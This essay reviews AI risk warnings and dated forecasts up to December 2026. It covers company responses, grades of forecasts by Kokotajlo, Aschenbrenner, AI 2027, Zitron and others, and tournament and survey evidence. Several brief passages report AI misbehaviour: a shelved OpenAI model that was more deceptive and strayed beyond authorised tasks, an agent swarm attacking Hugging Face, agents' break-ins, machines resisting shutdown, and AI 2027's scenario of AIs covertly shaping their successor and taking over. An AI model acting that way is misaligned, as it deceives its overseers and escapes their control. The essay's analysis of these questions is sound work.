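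Anthropic's chief executive joined in on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and wanted governments to make its competitors do the same.

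In the same essay he wrote that slowing down had "made little sense" when people proposed it in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. That is a fair point about experiments, but learning how to audit a company did not require a dangerous model. The 2023 letter also asked companies to use a pause to agree on safety rules that independent outside experts would audit, and Anthropic began something similar in October 2026.

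Several things the companies did that autumn cost them money or time:

- OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.
- It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short in alignment tests, and that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.
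- Anthropic put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's statement that no incident had caused the delay.

### Hearing, managing or profiting

A company that takes a warning seriously changes something it would rather have kept. The best example is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, because the reason was so unflattering. Saying that a model is too powerful to release can also advertise it, but few customers want a model that deceives them. OpenAI did release GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it lost one model and some weeks because of the warning.

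Anthropic's delay is harder to assess. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. His group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

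Much of the rest looks like managing, in that the company being warned about sets the terms. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions, as it did in the one on its research speed. OpenAI can ask its assessors to delay publication. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) notes that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. Outsiders can't rely much on a promise that the company can withdraw when it becomes expensive, and nothing binding has replaced it. By September, the government was dismissing the warnings more plainly than the companies were. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, and that President Trump called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" and then signed a voluntary accord with the companies.

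The companies certainly make money while they warn. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $1 billion at the end of 2024 to $30 billion by April 2026, according to Axios, and Nolan reports that it was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Quartz read an earlier essay by Amodei on the dangers partly as "a positioning statement". Critics have long argued that talk of risk serves the industry. But making money while warning doesn't show that the warnings bring in the money, and a cynical company could have published the same essays as a sincere one. The steps that hurt the companies' own interests are better evidence of sincerity than the essays are, and so far most of those steps have been small.

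| Claim | Grade, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Lemoine: LaMDA is sentient | Unresolved, with almost no evidence for it |
| Aschenbrenner: OpenAI could not stop a foreign government from stealing its secrets | Unresolved |
| The 2024 letter: companies can't all be relied on to disclose risks voluntarily | Partly borne out |
| Korbak and Balesni: the ability to monitor models through their reasoning is fragile | Partly borne out |
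| Amodei: a swarm of agents may be able to take over the internet by September 2027 | Unresolved |
| Hubinger: more than a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade | Unresolved |

The claim about disclosure gets a middle grade because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta did report their agents' break-ins, while the transparency index fell.

### Which records would show a dismissed forecast

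Suppose two employees each send a confidential file to a friend at another organisation. One has spent a year warning that the company's models are dangerous, and the other has never raised the subject. If the company fires only the first, the warnings probably contributed to the decision. If it fires both, it was enforcing a rule. Outsiders almost never learn about the second employee, so they can't make this comparison.

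The employees most afraid of a catastrophe also have the most reason to talk to outside researchers, journalists and politicians. A company that enforced its secrecy rules without regard to what people believed would therefore still fire many of them. This could explain why confidentiality comes up in nearly every one of these cases. Another possible explanation is that almost everyone breaks the secrecy rules a little, which makes them a convenient reason to fire someone.

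Proof that a company retaliated against an employee for a warning would not show that it had misjudged the forecast. A company may punish someone for saying something the company itself believes, because it doesn't want the public, its investors or its competitors to hear it. That is a serious wrong, and arguably worse than an honest mistake, but it doesn't support the strong form of the filtering claim, which is that companies judge forecasts badly.

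Showing that a company dismissed a forecast would require a written assessment of the forecast by somebody with the authority to act, made before the outcome was known. Showing that it fired a person for the forecast would require the date it began investigating them, the rule as it stood on that date, and a list of what happened to other people who broke it. Lemoine's case comes closest to meeting the first requirement, since Google says it reviewed his claim and found it false. In Gebru's case, Le Roux's remark about how reviewers treated his own papers is a small part of the evidence needed for the second. None of this evidence is public for the October firings. METR, which had worked with Korbak on the investigation, declined to comment.

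## Dated forecasts of rapid progress and of collapse, 2020 to 2026

Since 2020, several people have published detailed forecasts of fast progress in AI, and others have announced that the progress was over. Enough of their deadlines have passed to judge both groups. Those who expected fast progress were much more accurate about what machines would be able to do, though many of their dates were too early. They were less accurate about how people would respond.

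### Extending the trend lines

Most of the accurate forecasts came from one method. The forecaster measures how fast training compute, algorithmic efficiency and models' test scores have been rising, assumes they will keep rising at about the same rate, and estimates what a model at the projected levels could do. Gains in compute and efficiency multiply, so if companies triple their compute every year and better algorithms triple what they get out of it, three years of progress is equivalent to using 729 times the compute with the old algorithms.

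In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fell by roughly a tenth whenever training compute rose tenfold. GPT-3, which came out that May and was more than a hundred times as large as GPT-2, stayed on the trend. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer with no university or company post, argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that neural networks would keep gaining new abilities simply by getting larger and training on more data. Branwen called AI researchers' forecasts "an emperor sans garments" because the researchers had no coherent account of why GPT-3 had worked.

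According to Branwen's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written two years after the GPT-3 paper, readers mostly scoffed at the cost of training such a large model for moderate gains on tests. Within half a year the paper had won a prize and researchers were saying they had predicted it all along. This account is the recollection of an advocate of scaling, but some doubters put their views in writing. A blogger's reply to the scaling argument, *larger language models may disappoint you*, predicted that bigger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning.

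Researchers who scoffed at scaling dismissed a structural forecast that proved accurate, as the strong form of the filtering claim predicts. But OpenAI also had an institutional position, and it had staked its research on scaling. Branwen also wrongly expected few organisations to change their research plans because of GPT-3, "much less kick off an 'arms race'".

The method fails if one of the measurements is bad. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra used it to estimate a median date of about 2050 for AI that transforms the economy. The blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, later wrote that she was close on how much companies would spend and on the price of computing. But she expected algorithms to improve by 30 per cent a year, relying mainly on one paper about one image-recognition task, and they improved by 200 per cent a year. Over five years, that compounds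 to a 243-fold gain instead of the 3.7-fold gain she expected.

Extrapolating a trend also fails if the trend has little to do with the thing predicted. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has extended exponential curves for decades, and in *Futurist predictions* the engineer Dan Luu rated Kurzweil's forecasts 7 per cent accurate. In 2001 Kurzweil expected unlimited human lifespans by 2011, a forecast that measurements of computer chips could not support.

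### Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021, 15 months before ChatGPT came out, Daniel Kokotajlo was working at a small research nonprofit and wrote a story of the next five years in AI. He explained his reasoning to Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. At each stage, he asked what the obvious next step was. A model that predicts text well can, with more training, become a chatbot. A chatbot can write notes to itself to work towards a better answer. Several such models can then divide up a task and check one another's work, which he called a "bureaucracy" and developers now call an agent framework. He says he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

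| Forecast, and the year he gave | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue pays back the cost of training within about a year (2023) | OpenAI was earning about $2 billion a year by the end of 2023 | Borne out |
| The largest training run takes about 5 × 10²⁵ operations (2024) | Grok-2 took about 3 × 10²⁵ | Borne out |
| The United States restricts chip exports to China (2024) | It did so in late 2022 | Partly borne out |
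| New factories ease the chip shortage (2024) | The factories were late and the shortage got worse | Mistaken |
| Hype fades and chatbots stop gaining users quickly (2024) | Both kept growing | Mistaken |
| AI propaganda floods politics, and rival camps build separate internets (2024 to 2026) | Some propaganda appeared, but the internet did not split | Mistaken |
| Agents browse the web and work for long periods (2025) | They did | Borne out |
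| Models learn to be agents partly by playing games such as Diplomacy (2025) | Companies trained them on mathematics, coding and web research | Mistaken |
| Hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots (2026) | More than a billion do | Borne out |
| AI has not yet raised economic growth (2026) | Productivity has hardly moved, but spending on data centres has added to growth | Partly borne out |

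An earlier grading, *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), covered 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and found 19 right, 9 partly right and 7 wrong. That is 54 per cent right, or 67 per cent with half credit for those partly right. The State of AI Report, which forecasts only a year ahead, scores 48 and 57 per cent on the same measures. Kokotajlo's accuracy fell as he predicted further ahead, from 7 right out of 9 for 2022 to 7 out of 16 for 2024.

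These numbers are less reliable than they look. The grader spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who was working with Kokotajlo on his next forecast. Graders also disagree. Kokotajlo predicted that 2024 would bring no substantially larger models, which the evaluation lists among his most impressive forecasts but Collier counts among the things that didn't quite happen.

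His technical claims were generally more accurate than his claims about society, and when he misjudged the technology, he mostly expected too little of it.

### Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner published his essay in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him. He measured progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Training compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, for a combined tenfold annual gain, and he expected further gains from turning chatbots into agents. In four years, models had gone from roughly a preschooler's abilities to those of a clever high-school student. He argued that another jump of that size by 2027 could plausibly produce an AI that could do an AI researcher's job.

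He projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, an estimate that surprised people in 2024. Matthews puts the actual figure at $650 to $700 billion, so the projection was at least a fifth too low.

His revenue forecast, by contrast, was too high. *How did Leo do* (2026), an evaluation by Jamie Harris, treats it as his clearest miss, because he expected revenue to reach a rate of $100 billion a year by the middle of 2026 and the best figure in March was $60 billion. Readers objected that missing by less than a factor of two, with months to go, was hardly a failure. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion by July, but no single company had.

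He was more plainly wrong in forecasting that open models, which anyone can download and run, would fade. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) marks that forecast as wrong and, of his seven other major forecasts, marks three as on track, two as open, and two as too early to grade. The error matters to his larger argument about keeping AI secrets from China, because some of the best open models come from there. A commenter on *How did Leopold do* (2026) admired his record except on the China race, which is central to his thesis.

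### AI 2027 and its critics

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story in which an American company automates its coding and then its research. By mid-2027 its researchers wake to find the machines have done a week's work overnight. By autumn the AIs think in a language nobody can read, and the company catches them making their successor loyal to themselves. The company slows down in one ending, but in the other it carries on because China is two months behind, and in 2030 the AI kills most of humanity with biological weapons.

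The year in AI 2027's title was its authors' single most likely date for human-level AI. Their median estimates were later, as they explained in a note added in November 2025. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on the scenario's timeline, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, treated the scenario as fiction, not science. Collier had felt the same about parts of it. Kokotajlo concedes much of this, since a story with many details is far less likely to come true than any one of them. But he argues that writing everything out exposes gaps that a single number hides. Other critics called the scenario an investor pitch for OpenAI, although Kokotajlo had left that company over safety.

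At the end of 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, agreed on ten tasks for judging AI by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, published in September 2026, Marcus (2026) put the number solved at "approximately zero". One of the ten was to convert written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, and Claude's 17 million lines of Lean make a count of zero hard to defend.

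Lifland and Kokotajlo also graded their own forecasts. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75 per cent. Scores on a standard coding test had reached 74.5 per cent in mid-2025, well below the predicted 85. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the progression from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027, would last from late 2027 to mid-2029.

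Meanwhile their forecasts moved both later and earlier. At the start of 2026 Kokotajlo's median date was late 2029 for an automated coder, which he defined as AI so good that a company would sooner lay off all its human programmers than stop using it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that newspapers had made substantial errors in covering the change. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the date to mid-2028, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved it slightly earlier again.

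In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, worked out that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this below 4 per cent. All of them now think that AI able to replace a company's whole research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

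The scenario is behind schedule on most of its measurable predictions and ahead on one. That one may well be the most important, because faster research would speed up everything else. But it is an inference from a single company, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up.

The predictions graded so far all concern AI capabilities, money or computing power. The dates predicted for the takeover and the biological weapons have not yet arrived, and an accurate forecast of 2025 revenue does not partly confirm those predictions.

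### Forecasts that AI had peaked

In 2024, Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations firm and writes a newsletter with more than 80,000 subscribers, called generative AI "a dead-end technology that has peaked". Luu checked 26 of Zitron's predictions in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* and found all but one wrong. The table includes some of them, including two that Tsai (2026) reproduces in *Ed Zitron’s AI Predictions*.

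| Zitron's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Meta is "kind of a dying company" (2024) | Its revenue rose 22 per cent in 2024 and 22 per cent in 2025 |
| Google's target of 500 million Gemini users is so unrealistic that its chief executive should lose his job (2025) | Gemini reached 750 million |
| Cursor, which makes a coding tool, will sell cheaply, and even $10 billion is not plausible | It sold for $60 billion |
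| The AI bubble will pop by the second quarter of 2026 | It did not |

Zitron's reasoning was also wrong. He argued that models could never do much better than they did in 2024, because their tendency to make things up had fallen as far as it would go. But Luu had noticed that year that a model writes fairly decent code if a program makes it retry until the code runs and passes its tests. The result can improve this way even if each attempt is no more reliable than before.

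Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions without specifying good or bad ones, read the posts behind it, and dropped any prediction that no evidence could refute. He also left out one that came true, that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a great deal more money, because it was nearly certain anyway. These choices are defensible, but a more lenient grader could have counted a few more of Zitron's predictions as correct. His record would still be poor, because he made these forecasts with almost total confidence.

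One version of his financial argument is still unresolved. Tsai quotes a reader who thinks that heavy users will move to cheaper open models, leaving OpenAI and Anthropic unable to pay for the computing they have ordered, and that lenders and insurers could suffer if companies have built too many data centres. Such a crash would ruin investors, but it would not prove the claim that the models had peaked, because it would not make them any worse.

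Zitron was one of many who expected too little. In 2022 Marcus published an essay titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted such progress in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy". OpenAI's models had solved one of the million-dollar Millennium problems by September 2026, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of those problems, in November. Todd, one of the optimists, had given that a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

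### Dates that came too soon

In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one person by about the end of 2025. In August 2026 he said it would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus offered to bet him a million dollars on each forecast, and would have won the first bet, but Musk answered neither offer.

Other forecasts for 2025 were just as bold and just as wrong. *2025 in AI predictions* grades as false one that gave a 60 per cent chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. The programmer Victor Taelin said he was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his own company would have human-level AI by the end of 2025.

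In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve. Journalists checked six months later and found nothing close to that, according to The Glittering Eye's *Why Was He Wrong?* Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) gives 25 to 30 per cent as the usual estimate at large companies. AI does now write most of the code at the leading AI companies, so Amodei was early about firms like his own but wrong about the rest. In May 2025 he also warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. The five years run until 2030, and the losses measured so far are far smaller.

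Keenable lists 44 forecasts since 1950 that missed their deadlines. Six were Musk's, and only two of the 44 were too pessimistic. But the list can only include forecasts with deadlines, and people who think something will never happen don't usually give one, so it is weaker evidence for the sceptics than it looks.

Todd suggests correcting company leaders' forecasts, because whatever they expected in six months tended to happen in six to 18. If he is right, the people with the largest stake in AI forecast the past 18 months better than most academic researchers did. The filtering claim would imply the opposite, although forecasting accurately was easy for them because it was also good for business. Programme makers who wanted a sceptic regularly invited Zitron, whose income did not depend on AI succeeding, and journalists with no stake in the field gave his mistaken forecast a large audience.

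| Claim | Grade, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Branwen: larger neural networks will keep gaining new abilities | Borne out |
| Branwen: GPT-3 is unlikely to start an arms race | Mistaken |
| Aschenbrenner: about $520 billion of AI investment in 2026 | Borne out |
| Aschenbrenner: open models will fade | Mistaken |
| Aschenbrenner: AI able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027 | Unresolved |
| *AI 2027*: the pace of progress in 2025 and 2026 | Partly borne out |
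| *AI 2027*: AI escapes human control and kills most people by 2030 | Unresolved |
| Zitron: generative AI peaked in 2024 | Mistaken |
| Zitron: the bubble will pop by mid-2026 | Mistaken |
| Musk: AI smarter than any person by the end of 2025 | Mistaken |
| Amodei: AI writes 90 per cent of code by September 2025 | Mistaken |

### Bregman's two groups of experts

The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman (2026) uses this record to argue for alarm in *Yes, you should panic about AI*. He asks readers to imagine that, for over a decade, one group has said reasonable things and been wrong, while another has said things that sound insane and been right. His main example of the first group, which he used to agree with, is Zitron, and his main example of the second is Kokotajlo. Since Kokotajlo's group now expects a catastrophe, Bregman thinks people should listen.

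Bregman is right that anyone who relied on Zitron to learn what AI could do was badly misinformed. But he chose the groups himself after the results were in, and compared one of the worst sceptics with one of the best forecasters on the other side. Marcus, a sceptic, was more accurate than Musk about the end of 2025. Yudkowsky, who has warned of catastrophe for longer than almost anyone, once expected his own small team to build a superhuman AI by about 2010. Matthews, who broadly shares Bregman's change of heart, mentions the Extropians, an earlier circle of futurists whose speculation went badly wrong. Many people fit in neither group, including most of the researchers in Todd's survey, because they thought AI was real and improving but expected it to take longer.

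The successful forecasts are also closer to one correct prediction than to the dozens the scores imply. If models keep improving with scale, then chatbots get better, more people use them, revenue rises and companies buy more chips, so many of Kokotajlo's 19 hits depend on the same prediction. Most of Zitron's misses likewise follow from his belief that the models had stopped improving. Bregman himself writes that the successful forecasters made "one spectacularly successful bet", which was that the line on the graph would keep going up. It was an excellent bet, and they made it when most experts would not.

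The forecasters are not independent of one another either. Kokotajlo drew on Cotra's work on scaling, wrote the 2021 essay, led *AI 2027* and helped to grade it. Bregman says the world is five months ahead of the scenario, but that figure comes from the *AI 2027* team and applies only to their estimate of how much AI speeds up research. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many people revising their dates that month in response to the same METR report. If the report is wrong, most of the revised dates will be wrong too.

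Foster (2026), in *Do we really need to panic about AI?*, objects instead that Bregman predicts armageddon and then tells people to phone their representatives. That response is small compared with the threat, but this doesn't affect whether the forecast is true, and most people have no more powerful way to act.

Harms from AI are harder to forecast than its abilities. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay is the best available test of this, because it covers both and its dates have passed. He was right about agents and assistants but wrong about his main forecast of harm, a flood of propaganda. He used to say that governments and companies had been slower to misuse the technology than he had feared, but he now doubts that explanation and still isn't sure why he was wrong. He did better on the safety debate, predicting that researchers would set up situations in which a model could gain by treachery, and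 that people would then argue about what the confusing results meant.

Trends in compute are quite useful for predicting when a machine will be able to run a laboratory, but of very little use for predicting what it will try to do there or whether anyone will stop it. The deaths in *AI 2027* depend on both. Evidence on those two questions has to come from other sources, such as experiments on reward hacking and shutdown, whose results so far are worrying but mixed.

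## What separated the accurate warnings from the mistaken ones

Bregman compared one good forecaster with one bad one, but two people can't show what made the difference. The nine cases together are a better test, though still too few for statistics. Three of the cases have two rows each because they include two warnings that fared very differently.

| Warning | Type of claim | Warner's position | Critics' position | Grounds of rejection | Grade |
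|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener, 1960 | Mechanism: machines pursue the goal they have, not the one people meant | MIT mathematician | IBM engineer | Only what people put in comes out | Borne out |
| Turing and Good, 1951 to 1970 | Mechanism and dates: machines design better machines and overtake people by about 2000 | British mathematicians | A computer pioneer; few others replied | No point in building one | Mechanism partly borne out, dates mistaken |
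| Triple Revolution committee, 1964 | Trend already under way: machines are breaking the link between jobs and income | Activists, academics, writers | National commission with union and business members | Productivity and employment figures | Mistaken |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Limits: of AI's methods, and of digital computers | MIT philosopher | AI researchers | Wrong facts, no thought for bigger computers | Borne out on methods, mistaken on computers |
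| Lighthill, 1973 | Limit with a date: no general AI before 2000 | Cambridge mathematician | AI researchers | Better methods might still work | Borne out |
| Serbelloni group, 1972 | Mechanism: people lose control of systems too complex to understand | AI researchers | The same researchers | Too early to act | Partly borne out |
| Weizenbaum, 1976 | Mechanism: people grow attached to machines that only seem to understand | MIT computer scientist | AI researchers | Moralising, vague, political | Borne out |
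| Vinge to Bostrom, 1993 to 2016 | Mechanism: capable machines resist shutdown and gather resources | Mostly outside AI research | AI researchers | Too distant, no data | Partly borne out, several dates mistaken |
| *Stochastic Parrots*, 2021 | Mechanism: models absorb the prejudices of the web | Google employees and academics | Google managers | Incomplete account of other research | Borne out |
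| Lemoine, 2022 | Present fact: LaMDA is sentient | Google employee | Google, most researchers | No evidence | Unresolved, with almost no evidence for it |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Dates: a month-by-month rise in AI's abilities | Forecasters at a nonprofit | Cognitive scientist | Fiction, not science | Pace partly borne out |
| Zitron, 2024 to 2026 | Dates: AI peaked in 2024, bubble pops by mid-2026 | Newsletter writer | Engineer | Results contradict it | Mistaken |

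The warnings that held up best mostly describe a mechanism and give no date. Wiener and Weizenbaum also had small working examples. Wiener knew of a checkers program that beat its programmer, and Weizenbaum had watched people confide in a program with about fifty keywords. Good had no example of a machine that improved other machines, and his prediction of an intelligence explosion is still unresolved.

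Some of this advantage comes from how the forecasts are graded. A forecast that describes a mechanism without giving a date can come true in any year, so it would score better than a dated forecast, which has only one chance, even if the person who made it had no special insight.

The errors in dates also followed a pattern. Until about 2015, people who named a year for a dramatic advance nearly always named one that was too early, and people who said it would take longer, such as Lighthill and the commission of 1966, were usually right. Since about 2020, people who expected slower progress have done worse. In 2015 a sensible person could have concluded from the record that any AI forecast should be pushed back by a few decades, and would then have been very surprised by the next ten years.

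Whether the warner worked in the field mattered less. Weizenbaum and the Serbelloni group did and Lighthill didn't, but all of them got something important right. Lemoine had better access to LaMDA than almost anybody, but he had almost no evidence for his claim about it.

A critic's argument is a better guide to accuracy than the critic's job. The commission relied on measured quantities and was right about its decade. Critics such as Samuel, who argued from a principle about what machines can never do, have fared badly, as did Dreyfus when he went from criticising programs to setting limits on digital computers. Brown and Duguid, and later Ng, argued from what machines could not yet do. That argument holds only until the machines improve, so a critic who makes it needs to say which improvement would change his mind, as Etzioni eventually did.

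### The arithmetic of rejection

Suppose people issue 100 warnings, 10 of them accurate, and institutions reject 90 per cent of the accurate and mistaken ones alike. They will reject 9 accurate warnings and 81 mistaken ones. Someone who collects only the accurate warnings thirty years later will find that institutions rejected nine out of ten, and could mistake this for suppression because the collection leaves out the mistaken warnings, which were rejected at the same rate.

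The strong form of the filtering claim is true only if institutions reject accurate warnings at a higher rate than mistaken ones. Suppose they still reject 9 of the 10 accurate warnings (90 per cent) but only 63 of the 90 mistaken ones (70 per cent).

| | Accurate warnings rejected | Mistaken warnings rejected | Accurate share of those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions reject everything alike | 9 of 10 | 81 of 90 | 1 in 10 |
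| Institutions filter out accurate warnings | 9 of 10 | 63 of 90 | 1 in 28 |

The collector's list is identical in both rows. The difference lies entirely in the mistaken warnings, which hardly anyone collects.

Institutions are also hard to defend if they reject accurate and mistaken warnings at the same rate, as in the first row. A warning they accept is then no more likely to be accurate than one they reject, so an outsider learns nothing from their verdict. In the second row, 9 of the 72 rejected warnings are accurate but only 1 of the 28 accepted ones is, so an outsider would do better to believe the rejected warnings than the accepted ones.

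Even a complete record might not settle which row is true. If institutions rejected 70 per cent of all warnings regardless of accuracy, there would still be about a 15 per cent chance that they rejected at least nine of any ten accurate ones. A dozen warnings chosen because they are well documented are far too few to settle it.

These cases are limited evidence, but they do not fit the second row. The commission rejected the committee's mistaken forecast, AI researchers rejected Dreyfus's mistaken claim about digital computers, and Google rejected Lemoine's mistaken claim. The accurate warnings had a more mixed reception. Samuel rejected Wiener's warning, and many of Omohundro's listeners rejected his. But a research council acted on Lighthill's warning, the Serbelloni group wrote down its own, and Weizenbaum's reviewers mostly accepted the forecasts in his book, though they otherwise disliked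 it.

The strong claim has more support if promises count as well as warnings. In the 1960s AI researchers believed Simon's and Minsky's mistaken promises and rejected Dreyfus's accurate doubts. Something similar happened with neural networks. In 1969 Minsky and Papert published a book proving that simple networks could not do certain things. Muehlhauser quotes a standard textbook's account that money for this research "soon dwindled to almost nothing". Larger networks turned out to be the most successful method in the field's history. Unlike most critics, Minsky and Papert had a proof, but it applied only to the simple networks.

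Research on hazards outside AI also lacks a count of the mistaken warnings that regulators rejected. The European Environment Agency collected warnings that proved right, and Hansen and Tickner counted only alarms on which regulators had acted. Without that count, nobody can compare how often correct and mistaken warnings were rejected, whether they concerned chemicals or AI.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

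The organisers of a forecasting tournament record everyone's answers before anybody knows who is right, so the mistaken forecasts are kept along with the accurate ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks the results of a tournament the institute held in 2022. Some of the 169 participants were experts on a particular danger, such as AI, pandemics or nuclear war. The others were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on short-range questions about world events. Of the 172 questions they answered, 38 now have known answers.

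Four of the 38 concern tests of AI. Three of these are about standard question sets for language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth is about whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it did.

| Result that AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from AI experts |
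|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the experts and the people with no stake in AI expected too little progress, but the experts were less wrong. The four misses are closer to one error than to four, since anyone who thought language models would improve slowly was bound to get all four forecasts wrong.

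Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, partly because other experts did worse than superforecasters on their own subjects, which offset the AI experts' advantage. Experts on climate technology expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The same experts expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines removed only 0.01 million.

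In both AI and hydrogen, the experts expected more of the technology than the superforecasters did. This made the AI experts look wise and the hydrogen experts look foolish, though both groups may have had the same reasons for their optimism. A stake in a field seems to be a better guide to the direction of people's errors than to their size.

The institute also compared the forecasters with two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The median of all their answers was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule. The choice of questions somewhat favored the rules, because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

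The tournament was also meant to find out whether people who forecast well over a few years hold distinctive views about human extinction. So far, the correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of the long-term risks have all been close to zero. This gives little support to Bregman's advice to trust the people who got the last few years right, at least as a general rule. But only a handful of those questions concerned AI, and most of the tournament's questions have yet to resolve. On one of these, whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, experts gave a 9 per cent chance and superforecasters 1 per cent.

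### What AI researchers tell surveys

The research group AI Impacts surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The 2023 round reached 2,778 researchers, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) calls it the largest survey of its kind. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2047. Müller and Bostrom's respondents, in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, had given the same chance by a date between 2040 and 2050.

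Experts' answers to surveys depend a great deal on how the question is worded. AI Impacts asked some people when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could take over every occupation. The dates given for occupations were many decades later, though the two events sound nearly the same. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, treats this as a serious weakness of expert surveys and adds that they may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field.

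AI Impacts reports that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date of human-level performance moved earlier by one to five decades, depending on the question. The two surveys asked nearly identical questions, so this change is harder to blame on wording. They were only fourteen months apart, and ChatGPT came out in between. Such a large shift in so short a time suggests that the earlier dates rested on very little, but it also shows that researchers were willing to change their minds when they had new evidence.

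AI Impacts asked researchers about danger directly, whereas Etzioni had inferred their views on it from their views on dates. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report in the journal version of the results that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending again on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Respondents also broadly agreed that research on reducing the risks deserved a higher priority. Critics called the results alarmist, one of them in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond. Even if the true figure were half as large, it would be wrong to say that the field dismisses the danger. About half of the answers in Michie's survey fifty years earlier were not dismissive either.

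### The spring 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's forecasts from April and May. It defines artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming that most of the panel will agree this century that such a system exists, the median expert expected that agreement in 2050 and the median superforecaster expected it in 2047.

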